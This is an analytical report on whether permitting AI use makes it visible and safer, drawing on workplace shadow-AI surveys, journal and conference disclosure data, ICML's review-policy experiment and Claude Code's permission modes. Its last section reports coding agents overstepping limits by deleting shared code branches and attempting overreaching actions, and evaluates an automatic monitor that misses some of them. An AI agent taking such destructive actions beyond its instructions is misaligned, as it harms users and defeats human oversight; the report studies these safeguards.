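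A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It finds no clear change in overall output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a reported bug. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the block, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block.

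The studies disagree about whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt programmers, but an effect in either direction suggests that the block kept at least some of them from using it for a few days. Where output didn't change, programmers may have evaded the block, never relied much on ChatGPT, or switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available.

A workplace ban could deter more people than Italy's block did. The Italian order applied to OpenAI, not its users, so someone with a VPN risked no penalty, while an employee who breaks a company rule could be fired. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, so people may have used them mainly on private devices at home. If so, the block moved some AI use to where employers could see less of it.

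### Surveys of forbidden use

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,000 people around the world for a 2025 study. Canale and Soulis report that 58 percent of employees said they regularly used AI at work, more often through free public tools than ones their employer provided. Forty-four percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used it.

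Neither the 44 percent nor the 61 percent figure shows how many people keep using AI when a rule forbids it altogether. The 44 percent who broke an AI policy would include an employee who pasted one confidential document into a chatbot that the company allows. The 61 percent may include people who hid AI use that their employer permits.

Vendor surveys give very different estimates of unauthorized AI use. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, found that 49 percent of 2,000 British and American employees used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned, according to *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*. An opinion article in TechRadar cites a figure of more than 80 percent from the security company UpGuard. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to hospitals, surveyed more than 500 healthcare workers, and 17 percent admitted using an unauthorized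 tool, according to IT Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026).

Part of the spread comes from the word "unsanctioned", which covers both tools an employer has forbidden and tools nobody has reviewed yet. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* notes that the term includes both a marketer who transcribes a public webinar with an unapproved app and an engineer who pastes live company data into a chatbot. The same page withdrew an earlier claim that shadow AI had tripled to 45 percent of employees in a year, because the underlying figure, from the telecom company Verizon, measured how often people used any AI, approved or not, on company devices.

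A practice can be unauthorized even if no employer has banned it. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) examines physicians' use of tools such as ChatGPT in their work. EU rules require AI tools to pass an assessment before clinical use, and general-purpose chatbots haven't done so. A doctor who asks one about a diagnosis is therefore using an unauthorized tool, whatever the hospital's policy.

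Many employers also don't enforce the rules they have. Newswire's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* describes a survey of health systems in which 24 percent of respondents reported a clear, enforced policy on chatbots, while 52 percent had a policy that staff barely knew about or that nobody consistently enforced. APMdigest describes a similar gap across companies generally, with 91 percent of IT decision-makers saying their organization had AI policies but only 54 percent saying it enforced clear ones and monitored for unauthorized use. Frequent breaches of a rule that nobody enforces are weak evidence about what an enforced ban would do.

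### Companies with and without a ban

A survey by Section, a company that sells AI training, comes closer to testing condition 1 because it compares workers under a ban with workers whose employers have no policy. According to Section's *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, 43 percent of knowledge workers use AI regularly at companies that ban it, compared with 64 percent at companies with no stated policy. About 23 percent use it at least weekly under a ban, compared with at least 33 percent where there is no policy.

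If the two groups of workers are otherwise alike, the bans stop about a third of the people who would have used AI, although Section concludes that banning AI "doesn't work". Under the break-even rule, permission would reduce total harm only if oversight removed more than a third of the harm. If oversight covered half of all use, it would have to cut the harm from that use by about two thirds. The requirement would be higher if permission came with paid accounts and training, which would probably attract more users than a company's silence does.

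Secrecy could offset some of the ban's benefit. Section finds that AI users at companies with a ban or no policy know less about AI than users at companies that approve of it, and only 23 percent of them use a paid tool. Free tools often give users less control over their data. If these disadvantages made each hidden use 25 percent more harmful, a ban that stopped a third of use would reduce total harm by only about a sixth. Section's comparison can't show that secrecy causes the lack of knowledge, because companies that approve of AI may hire people who are better at it.

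The same problem affects the gap between 43 and 64 percent, since companies choose whether to ban AI. Section says bans are common in healthcare and finance because those industries handle sensitive data. Workers there might be wary of chatbots even without a ban, in which case the comparison exaggerates the ban's effect. Companies may also ban AI after discovering that employees use it heavily, as Samsung did after its source code leaked. The comparison would then understate the ban's effect, because more than 64 percent of their workers might have used AI without it.

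A ban can also change who works at a company. One participant told Cha and colleagues, "I won't work at a company that doesn't use GenAI". If enough people who feel this way leave, AI use at the company falls even though nobody has given it up.

### What self-reports cannot show

Employees who use AI despite a ban have a reason to deny it. Suppose a quarter of the AI users at companies with bans told Section that they didn't use AI, while everyone at companies without a policy answered honestly. True use under a ban would then be 57 percent, and the bans would be stopping only about a tenth of would-be users instead of a third.

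Researchers can reduce this problem with a *list experiment*. They show half of the respondents four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "I have used an AI tool that my employer forbids". Respondents say only how many of the statements are true for them, so nobody has to admit directly to using a forbidden tool. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40 percent of people have used one.

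Other errors are harder to fix. Alex Tyrrell, chief technology officer of Wolters Kluwer's health division, told IT Brew that healthcare workers may not know which tools are allowed, and that AI features keep appearing in software they already use. Workers who don't recognize a feature as AI can't report using it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* argues against bans after research with more than 70 executives, but executives may know even less than workers do, because they are poorly placed to see what their employees hide.

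The share of people who use AI under a ban is also a poor measure of total harm. In Section's survey, 43 percent used AI regularly despite a ban, but only about 6 percent used it every day. Some may have kept to harmless tasks such as rewording an email, but KPMG reports that almost half of employees admit uploading sensitive company information to unauthorized platforms. In another survey, described in TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease*, 44 percent of users said they or their co-workers had put confidential data into unauthorized tools. Questions about co-workers inflate the total, since several people may be describing the same colleague.

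Stated intentions are even weaker evidence. Software AG found that 46 percent of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban, according to TechRadar. People may say this in a survey but obey when their employer threatens to discipline them. *Shadow AI explained*, a page from the security vendor Vectra AI, first states that nearly half of employees "continue" using personal accounts after a ban, but later says they "would continue". The first wording makes an intention look like observed behavior.

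Network records avoid dishonest answers, but they miss anyone who has switched to using AI on a phone. More than half of the IT decision-makers in a survey described by APMdigest said employees' use of personal devices for AI tasks had created a blind spot. A good test would combine network records with anonymous surveys at a company that lifted its ban in some offices several months before others.

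### The claim that approved tools cut unauthorized use by 89 percent

Writers who oppose bans often say that unauthorized AI use falls by 89 percent when employers provide approved tools. If that were true in most workplaces, it would be strong evidence for conditions 1 and 2, because nearly everyone who had been hiding their AI use would have switched to a tool their employer could monitor.

The figure has no traceable source. TechRadar attributes it to "one healthcare system" that replaced its ban with approved tools, but doesn't name the system or cite a study. Vectra AI also mentions a single healthcare system, adds that clinicians there saved 32 minutes a day, and credits a 2026 article in the trade publication Healthcare Brew. Elsewhere on the same page, Vectra AI attributes the figure to "healthcare organizations", then presents it as a general rule about what happens when employers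 provide approved tools.

Searches have not turned up the Healthcare Brew article. Its sister publication, IT Brew, covered shadow AI in healthcare in February 2026 without mentioning the figure. Del Águila's *Shadow AI Is Not a Policy Problem, It Is a Strategy Signal* attributes the 89 percent to research Microsoft published at RSAC 2026, a cybersecurity conference. But Microsoft's *Protect your enterprise from shadow AI and more* (2026), which describes its announcements for the conference, does not include that number. Microsoft did report that nearly one in three employees use unapproved AI agents, but that doesn't show what happens when an employer approves an AI tool.

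Del Águila infers from the figure that nearly all shadow AI fills a gap left by employers. Even if the 89 percent were accurate, it couldn't support this, because it comes from one hospital system, whose staff may not resemble workers elsewhere. It also wouldn't show whether total harm fell. When an employer approves the chatbot its staff were secretly using, much of the "unauthorized" use disappears even if nobody behaves differently.

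Suppose 200 employees of a hospital secretly use chatbots. The hospital introduces an approved chatbot, and 700 people use it while 22 continue to use others in secret. Unauthorized use has fallen by 89 percent, but the number of AI users has more than tripled. If everyone uses AI equally often, total harm rises unless each approved use does at least about 75 percent less harm than a secret one.

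### Institutions that chose approved tools

Samsung reversed its 2023 ban in favor of developing an internal AI tool, according to Vectra AI. Vectra presents this as evidence that bans fail, but doesn't say how many employees used chatbots during or after the ban. A company might replace a ban because too many people ignored it, or because people obeyed it and their work suffered.

Providence, a health system with 52 hospitals, built an internal version of ChatGPT and offered it to 120,000 employees instead of relying on a ban. Its managers thought that blocking ChatGPT would push staff to use it unmonitored on their own computers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT*. A pediatric medical center launched a similar tool in November 2023 so that staff could securely use a chatbot with patient information. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language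 model chatbot* studies how employees used it and notes that there is little data on such tools in hospitals. Records from an approved chatbot can show that it is popular, but not how many of its users had used a public chatbot before or still do.

Italy has some before-and-after data because its regulator also lifted a ban after the provider responded to its concerns. According to *Beyond Code*, searches for VPNs fell back to their earlier level once ChatGPT returned, which is consistent with people no longer seeking workarounds when they have permission. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that most of the jump had faded within the first week, so much of the decline came before the ban ended. The Italian case also shows that a ban can give a regulator leverage over a provider even while some users evade it.

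The shift appears slower across healthcare as a whole than the 89 percent claim suggests. *Healthcare workers are making a worrying amount of security mistakes at work* reports that shadow AI in the sector fell from 87 to 71 percent over a year. More organizations were introducing approved tools, but the share using software to control what data employees send to AI tools also rose, from 31 to 54 percent. Either change could explain the decline. Jessica Lamb, a McKinsey partner who works with healthcare companies, told IT Brew that shadow AI had become "much less of a problem" as most organizations adopted an approved model and explained its limits more clearly.

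Unauthorized AI use remains common even when employers provide approved tools. In research that TechTarget describes, 79 percent of organizations officially provided AI services, yet 53 percent of knowledge workers admitted using unsanctioned ones. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* describes a survey in which 80 percent of American office workers used AI but only 22 percent relied exclusively on their employer's tools.

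One likely reason is that the approved tools aren't good enough. In a vendor survey reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52 percent of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33 percent said those tools fully met their needs. Approval can also come too late. A hospital that takes a year to approve a chatbot has in effect banned it for that year, and Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that physicians are adopting AI faster than health systems can evaluate it.

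Some employers forbid only the most dangerous uses and direct people to an approved tool when they attempt one. Microsoft's workplace browser offers a version of this. When an employee types sensitive data into a public chatbot, the browser can record the attempt or block it. A blocked user sees an explanation and a button that sends the same request to Microsoft's own assistant. The employer learns about attempted breaches without banning chatbots altogether, but only while employees are signed in to that browser.

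CultureAI, which sells a similar product, says the amount of identifiable patient data reaching public AI tools fell by 92 percent in one quarter at an unnamed British healthcare group. It credits the drop more to warnings at the moment of use than to blocking. Measuring this data is more useful than counting unauthorized users, because the rule exists partly to prevent leaks of patient data. But CultureAI describes no comparison group, and some clinicians may have responded to the warnings by switching to their phones.

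## Whether permission makes AI use visible: evidence from science

An employer that approves a chatbot usually can't tell how much secret AI use remains. In scientific publishing, researchers can compare what authors disclose with traces of AI in their papers. The experience of journals that permit AI if authors disclose it shows how much an overseer learns by permitting a practice and asking people to report it, although these journals aren't lifting a ban.

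### Journals that require disclosure

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the AI policies of 5,114 highly cited journals. In January 2025, 3,556 let authors use AI writing tools but required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy, 27 prohibited AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure.

Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found that only 76, or about 0.1 percent, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate was rising, but it had reached only 0.43 percent by the first quarter of 2025.

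To estimate actual use, they analyzed the adjectives in 5.2 million abstracts, since language models use some adjectives much more often than human authors do. Suppose an adjective appears in 1 percent of human-written abstracts and 11 percent of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3 percent of all abstracts this year, AI probably helped write about a fifth of the year's abstracts. The real method combines many adjectives, and it can estimate AI use across a large group of papers but can't identify which ones used AI.

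This estimate was about 40 times the disclosure rate for early 2025, which implies that about 17 percent of papers contained AI-assisted writing. Three other methods, including a commercial AI detector, showed similar trends.

Some authors who seem to have hidden AI use may have followed the rules. He and Bu looked for statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. Some policies also exempt "light editing". A critic quoted by Bradford in The Scientist wants publishers to drop that exemption because it has no clear boundary. But these explanations are unlikely to account for the whole gap between AI use and disclosure. Even if the true disclosure rate in early 2025 was ten times what He and Bu found, about three quarters of AI-assisted papers would still have carried no disclosure.

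The policies seem to have made little difference. AI use grew about as fast at journals with a policy as at journals without one. About two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, but roughly 70 percent of journals had one, so authors were apparently no more likely to disclose when a journal asked them to. This comparison is rough because there were only 76 disclosures. The policies were also new, and some authors probably submitted their papers before they existed.

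Medical education shows a similar gap between AI use and disclosure. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 articles, of which about 2.5 percent disclosed AI use. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers across fields, 81 percent said they used AI somewhere in their work.

### Conferences where many authors disclosed

Computer scientists publish much of their work as full papers at conferences, and disclosure is far more common there. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64 percent of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40 percent of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference.

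The ICLR figure limits how many authors could have concealed their AI use, because even if every author used AI, at least 64 percent disclosed it. The detection company Pangram independently scanned the papers and classified 61 percent as mostly or entirely human-written, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Many authors therefore disclosed AI use that a detector might have missed, such as light polishing or help with code.

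A disclosure requirement can't by itself explain the difference between 64 percent and 0.43 percent, because most of the journals had one too. The way ICLR asked may have mattered more. It told authors to describe any AI use both in the paper and on the submission form, and warned that it could reject papers that broke its rules. Authors may never open the page of instructions that contains a journal's AI policy, but everyone who submits a paper to ICLR has to fill in the form.

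The effect of threatening rejection is harder to determine. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but the papers were already under review. Its later account shows that it mostly pursued AI-generated reviews and references to nonexistent papers, not missing disclosures. EMNLP authors could disclose AI use in a checklist that the conference published with each accepted paper, and they also risked rejection for misleading answers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Yet the disclosure rate at EMNLP was 24 points lower, perhaps because the society behind the conference requires disclosure only for some kinds of use.

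The journals and conferences differ in other ways too. AI researchers are unusually comfortable with AI, and the conference papers are more recent than most of the journal papers. Nobody has randomly assigned authors to different disclosure rules, so the comparison shows at most that permission can lead a majority of users to disclose their AI use in a field where admitting it carries little penalty.

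### What the statements reveal

A high disclosure rate means little if the statements leave out the uses that matter. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary it was to disclose AI help with each of 21 research tasks. Creating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses scored 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5.

Authors mostly disclosed using AI for a harmless task, editing text. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5 percent mentioned editing and 2.1 percent mentioned synthetic data. These figures might reflect actual use, since far more people polish text than generate data. But readers would not know if an author used AI for both and mentioned only the polishing, which could also have happened.

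Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained exactly the same disclosure, which said that AI helped with wording and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. The papers had no authors in common, and a detector classified the statement as AI-generated. Different teams had apparently asked a chatbot to write their disclosure or copied an existing one. Authors can therefore satisfy the rule without describing how they used AI, although these 95 make up less than 1 percent of all the ICLR statements and don't show that most disclosures are empty.

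Even boilerplate disclosures have some value to an overseer. An author who signs a statement that AI played no part in the experiments can't plead confusion about the rules if evidence later shows otherwise. An honest statement can also protect its author, since, as Mohapatra and Pruthi note, someone wrongly flagged by a detector can point to what they disclosed in advance. But the conference still can't use boilerplate to identify which papers need a closer look.

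ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, written for the following conference, tries to fix this by requiring a disclosure section. Authors must report AI help with tasks such as proposing hypotheses, proving theorems and interpreting results, while reporting help with readability is only recommended. The policy also supplies a template that matches the one Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed almost word for word. Listing specific tasks makes omissions harder to excuse, but the template could also produce thousands of nearly identical statements, so a higher disclosure rate would be weak evidence that authors had become more honest.

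Even a complete disclosure statement wouldn't show whether the work is sound. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) argues that disclosure records how authors used a model, while responsible use requires them to understand and defend the claims it helped produce. An author can truthfully report that AI suggested a statistical test without knowing whether it was the right one. Disclosure can therefore meet condition 2 (visibility) without meeting condition 3 (safety).

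### Why people conceal permitted use

People may hide AI use that breaks no rule because others will think less of them for it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), as summarized by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, found that people see employees who get help from AI as less competent, less motivated and less hireable than employees who get help from a person. Schilke and Reimann (2025) conclude in *The transparency dilemma* that disclosing AI use erodes trust.

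In a 2023 experiment, Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans, none recruited as experts, to judge a scientist who had delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Mirończuk recounts that participants found delegation to the model less morally acceptable than delegation to the student, trusted the scientist less to oversee future projects, and expected less accurate results. Participants didn't learn whether the scientist had checked the model's work, so a disclosure that described the checking might have done less damage. Journal editors might also react differently from the general public.

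Authors face a slightly different choice, between disclosing AI use and saying nothing. In a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, which Mohapatra and Pruthi describe, people who read research abstracts without a disclosure speculated about whether AI had written them. A disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Readers rated abstracts written by a human and edited by AI highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust.

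These findings are compatible if the penalty depends on both what people admit and what readers already suspect. Once readers assume that everyone uses AI, an author no longer protects their reputation by staying silent, and admitting to some polishing does it almost no harm. Admitting that AI designed the experiment could still damage it badly. This would explain why computer scientists disclose AI use so often and why they mostly disclose polishing.

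In the terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model, a loss of reputation is part of the penalty for reporting. A journal can promise not to punish disclosure, but it can't stop readers from thinking less of the author. When the chance of being caught is also tiny, the author is better off staying silent.

Researchers also fail to disclose AI use for reasons other than shame. In a survey of 777 researchers, some didn't disclose because they had decided for themselves that their AI use was appropriate, or because it had become so normal. Others may forget. In an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people completed writing and idea-generation tasks alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether a sentence or idea was their own, and made the most mistakes about work that had mixed the two.

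A better form could help people who forget or don't know what to report. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one that asks about AI use task by task and then drafts the statement. In a test with 31 academic authors, it produced longer and more complete statements without making the authors less comfortable with disclosing. Because all the participants wrote a statement, the study can't show whether the form would persuade people who would otherwise stay silent.

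### ICML's two policies

In 2026, ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried a ban on AI use and conditional permission side by side for peer reviewers, who read submissions and recommend which to accept. It had banned reviewers from using AI the year before. Some senior researchers told the organizers that such bans were unrealistic, while others said reviewers who left the job to AI were destroying authors' trust.

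*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of past reviewers in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 1,100 people and heard from 150. Several asked why a complete ban wasn't an option, so the organizers added that option, wrote to another 500 people, and heard from 74. About 40 percent of this second group strongly preferred a ban when reviewing, while about 30 percent strongly preferred permission. About half would require a ban for reviews of their own papers. About 40 percent of respondents said that losing AI's help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing.

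ICML therefore offered two policies. The conservative policy prohibited all AI use. The permissive one let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. For example, ICML suggested that a reviewer could ask a chatbot to explain the mathematics, write down the paper's strengths and weaknesses without it, then use it to improve the wording. Reviewers could upload a paper only to services that don't train on it, a condition the organizers admitted they couldn't realistically enforce.

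Authors chose whether to require the conservative policy for their paper. Those who did had to be willing to review under it too, which discouraged them from demanding a restriction they wouldn't accept themselves. Authors required the ban for 29 percent of main-track papers, far fewer than the survey had suggested. Among reviewers, 16 percent preferred the ban, 34 percent preferred permission and 50 percent accepted either.

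The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that a hidden test, followed by a manual check of every flagged case, found that 506 reviewers had used AI in 795 reviews despite agreeing not to. The conference deleted the reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and the conference rejected their 497 papers, including some with co-authors who had presumably done nothing wrong.

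The test was designed to avoid false accusations, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban. But it could catch only careless violations. The 795 reviews it caught were about 1.5 percent of those written under the ban, and other evidence suggests that the real rate of violations was many times higher.

### How permission can weaken detection

Under a total ban, any sign of AI in a review is evidence of a violation, but once reviewers may use AI for polishing, the same sign may be innocent. Before the conference, Agarwal and colleagues warned that allowing polishing would rule out certain tools for detecting forbidden use. They allowed it anyway because about 70 percent of the reviewers they surveyed said they were likely to use AI that way.

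Suppose AI writes 50 out of 1,000 reviews outright and polishes another 300. A detector flags 45 of the AI-written reviews and 90 of the polished ones. All 135 flagged reviewers broke the rules if the organizers banned both uses, but if polishing was allowed, only 45 did, and the organizers would accuse two innocent people for every guilty one. Research on five real detectors found that they often classified human reviews polished by AI as AI-written.

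ICML's enforcement shows the effect of permitting AI use. Its hidden test flagged about 2.9 percent of reviews under the permissive policy, nearly twice the rate under the ban. While a positive result under the ban proved that a reviewer had broken a promise, the organizers punished none of the reviewers flagged under the permissive policy, because it allowed them to use AI.

This is a drawback of permission, but an overseer can reduce it by punishing bad results instead of AI use. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it. When two detectors both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, the conference told the senior researcher in charge of the paper, who judged the review's quality. For submissions, ICLR checked whether the cited works existed and rejected papers with invented references after at least three people had looked at each one. An invented reference is a violation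 whether or not the author was allowed to use AI. This approach works only for harms that leave evidence in the finished work, so it can't detect whether a reviewer let a chatbot decide that a paper was weak.

### Reviews under the two policies

ICML also ran a randomized experiment, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Among papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, the organizers randomly moved 10 percent (1,686) to the ban. They also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either one. Afterward, 1,311 reviewers answered an anonymous survey.

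| Measure | AI banned | Limited AI allowed | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Yes |
| Average paper score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 | Yes |
| Average length of reviews, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | Yes |
| Reviews in which a detector found signs of AI | 51.8% | 64.6% | Yes |
| Reviewers who said they used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% | No |
| Reviewers who admitted a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% | No |

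The detector results are the best available evidence on condition 1, because reviewers were randomly assigned to the ban. Signs of AI were only about a fifth less common under the ban. If the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of purely human reviews, the true reduction would be slightly larger, about 23 percent. The detector can't measure uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a chatbot to explain a proof, and the ban may have reduced those uses by more.

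The survey suggests that the ban was much more effective, stopping about three quarters of use. But reviewers under the ban had a reason to deny using AI, even in an anonymous survey, and many had chosen the ban because they didn't want to use AI.

Permission seems to have made reviewers more candid. Across the whole conference, the detector found signs of AI in 41 to 53 percent of reviews written under the ban, depending on which policy the reviewers had asked for, but only 22.5 percent of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using it. Under the permissive policy, the detector found signs of AI in 63 to 71 percent of reviews, while 91.5 percent of reviewers said they had used it.

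This is encouraging for condition 2, although the survey reached only about 7 percent of reviewers and excluded those the conference had caught. The reviewers also answered anonymously, so they risked nothing by answering truthfully. Journal authors, whose disclosures carry their names, have been much less forthcoming.

The reviewers' admissions are less encouraging. Under the permissive policy, 24 percent said they had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16 percent to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15 percent to identify strengths or weaknesses. The policy prohibited all three because they hand over judgment to AI. In total, 36.5 percent reported at least one prohibited use. Under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted a violation, including some who had only polished their wording. By the reviewers' own accounts, handing over judgment was therefore more common when some AI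 use was allowed. Part of the difference may be because reviewers were more candid under the permissive policy, or because those who liked AI had asked for that policy. But it is also what one would expect if allowing AI for small tasks leads people to use it for larger ones. Several respondents described a "slippery slope", and others said they had been unsure which uses were allowed or had too many papers to review.

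The extra AI use had no measurable effect on decisions, and acceptance rates and scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw reviewing rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Half of that difference in ratings disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, and all of it disappeared when they compared randomly assigned reviewers of the same paper.

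AI could have done harm without changing the averages, for example by leading reviewers to accept some bad papers and reject the same number of good ones. The two groups also differed less in their AI use than in their rules, since about half of the reviews under the ban showed signs of AI. Still, the experiment doesn't support the fear that limited permission would noticeably distort the results of peer review, and it suggests that the ban achieved little to justify rejecting 497 papers.

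Survey respondents often proposed that conferences provide an AI tool and record how reviewers use it. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, is testing a version of this in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with a chatbot built into the reviewing site, or with the same chatbot and more structured guidance. Organizers could use such a tool to see what reviewers ask for without relying on their memory or honesty. Kim and colleagues caution, though, that providing a tool doesn't ensure that reviewers will use only that one. A reviewer who wants a chatbot to write the whole review can still use a different one.

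## Coding agents without permission prompts: a test and field data

Coding agents are a better test than peer review of condition 3, that being in view makes a practice safer. When an agent deletes a company's database, the damage is obvious, whereas any harm from a reviewer letting a chatbot judge a paper leaves little evidence. The risky practice is letting an agent act on a computer without asking permission first. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, advised against this except on isolated machines, where mistakes can't reach anything important. Many users did it anyway, and in 2026 Anthropic gave them an approved substitute.

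### Why people stopped reading the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode lets the agent read the files in its project but requires the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This could prevent accidents like one at Anthropic, where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository.

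Developers may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, most of them probably for harmless commands. Users accepted 93 percent of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 percent by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People who have approved many such requests tend to stop paying attention to them, which is called *approval fatigue*.

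A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since someone who read every prompt would also approve 97 percent of them if 97 percent were harmless. Anthropic notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, but people often reject a plan because they want to improve it rather than because it is dangerous.

An independent survey is more informative. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The figure was nearly as high, 61 percent, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70 percent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among the others. Differences in how much they used agents did not explain that gap. The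 sample wasn't representative and the habits were self-reported, but the results give little reason to think warnings alone would make developers read the prompts.

Besides fatigue, repeated approval may reflect pressure to deliver work, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests. Some prompts would be hard to judge even with plenty of time. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the user's files.

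### How common bypassing became

Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the name of the command that starts it and recommends it only for isolated machines. But according to figures Anthropic published in August, 25 percent of interactive sessions began in this mode. The figures also show that 62 percent of users had used it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

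The 62 percent figure exaggerates the problem because it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. The 25 percent figure is a better measure of regular bypassing, although some of those sessions presumably ran on isolated machines, as Anthropic recommends. But many people who stayed in manual mode had written rules that removed most of its protection. As of June, 5 percent of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program to run.

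Experienced users turned the prompts off more often. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they weren't necessarily being reckless.

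These figures support condition 1 only weakly, because Anthropic discouraged bypassing permission prompts but provided a mode for doing it. Anthropic could have removed that mode, which would have been easier than policing agent scaffolds built by outsiders. But users could still have written broad permission rules, accepted every prompt or switched to a rival product.

The case also provides little evidence about condition 2. Anthropic could already count how many people turned off the prompts, so a substitute wasn't needed to make the practice visible. Any gain in safety had to come from checking what the agent did.

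### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The approved substitute, called auto mode, replaces most prompts with an automatic check that reviews actions before they run. It allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky.

Anthropic compared this check with human review in an experiment it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study measured. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

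The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode would have allowed only six of the commands they stopped, so using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

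This is strong evidence that the prompts are a poor safeguard for people in that situation. Real developers may do better, because the testers had no code or customers of their own to protect. But the testers also had reason to be unusually careful, because they knew they were being evaluated.

The result for auto mode should be read with more caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, and an obviously dangerous command may be easier to catch than a plausible mistake. In March, Anthropic had tested the check on 52 real overreaching actions that its agents had attempted while working for its staff, and the check missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Even 30 percent would be far better than the testers' performance, although the two tests used different commands.

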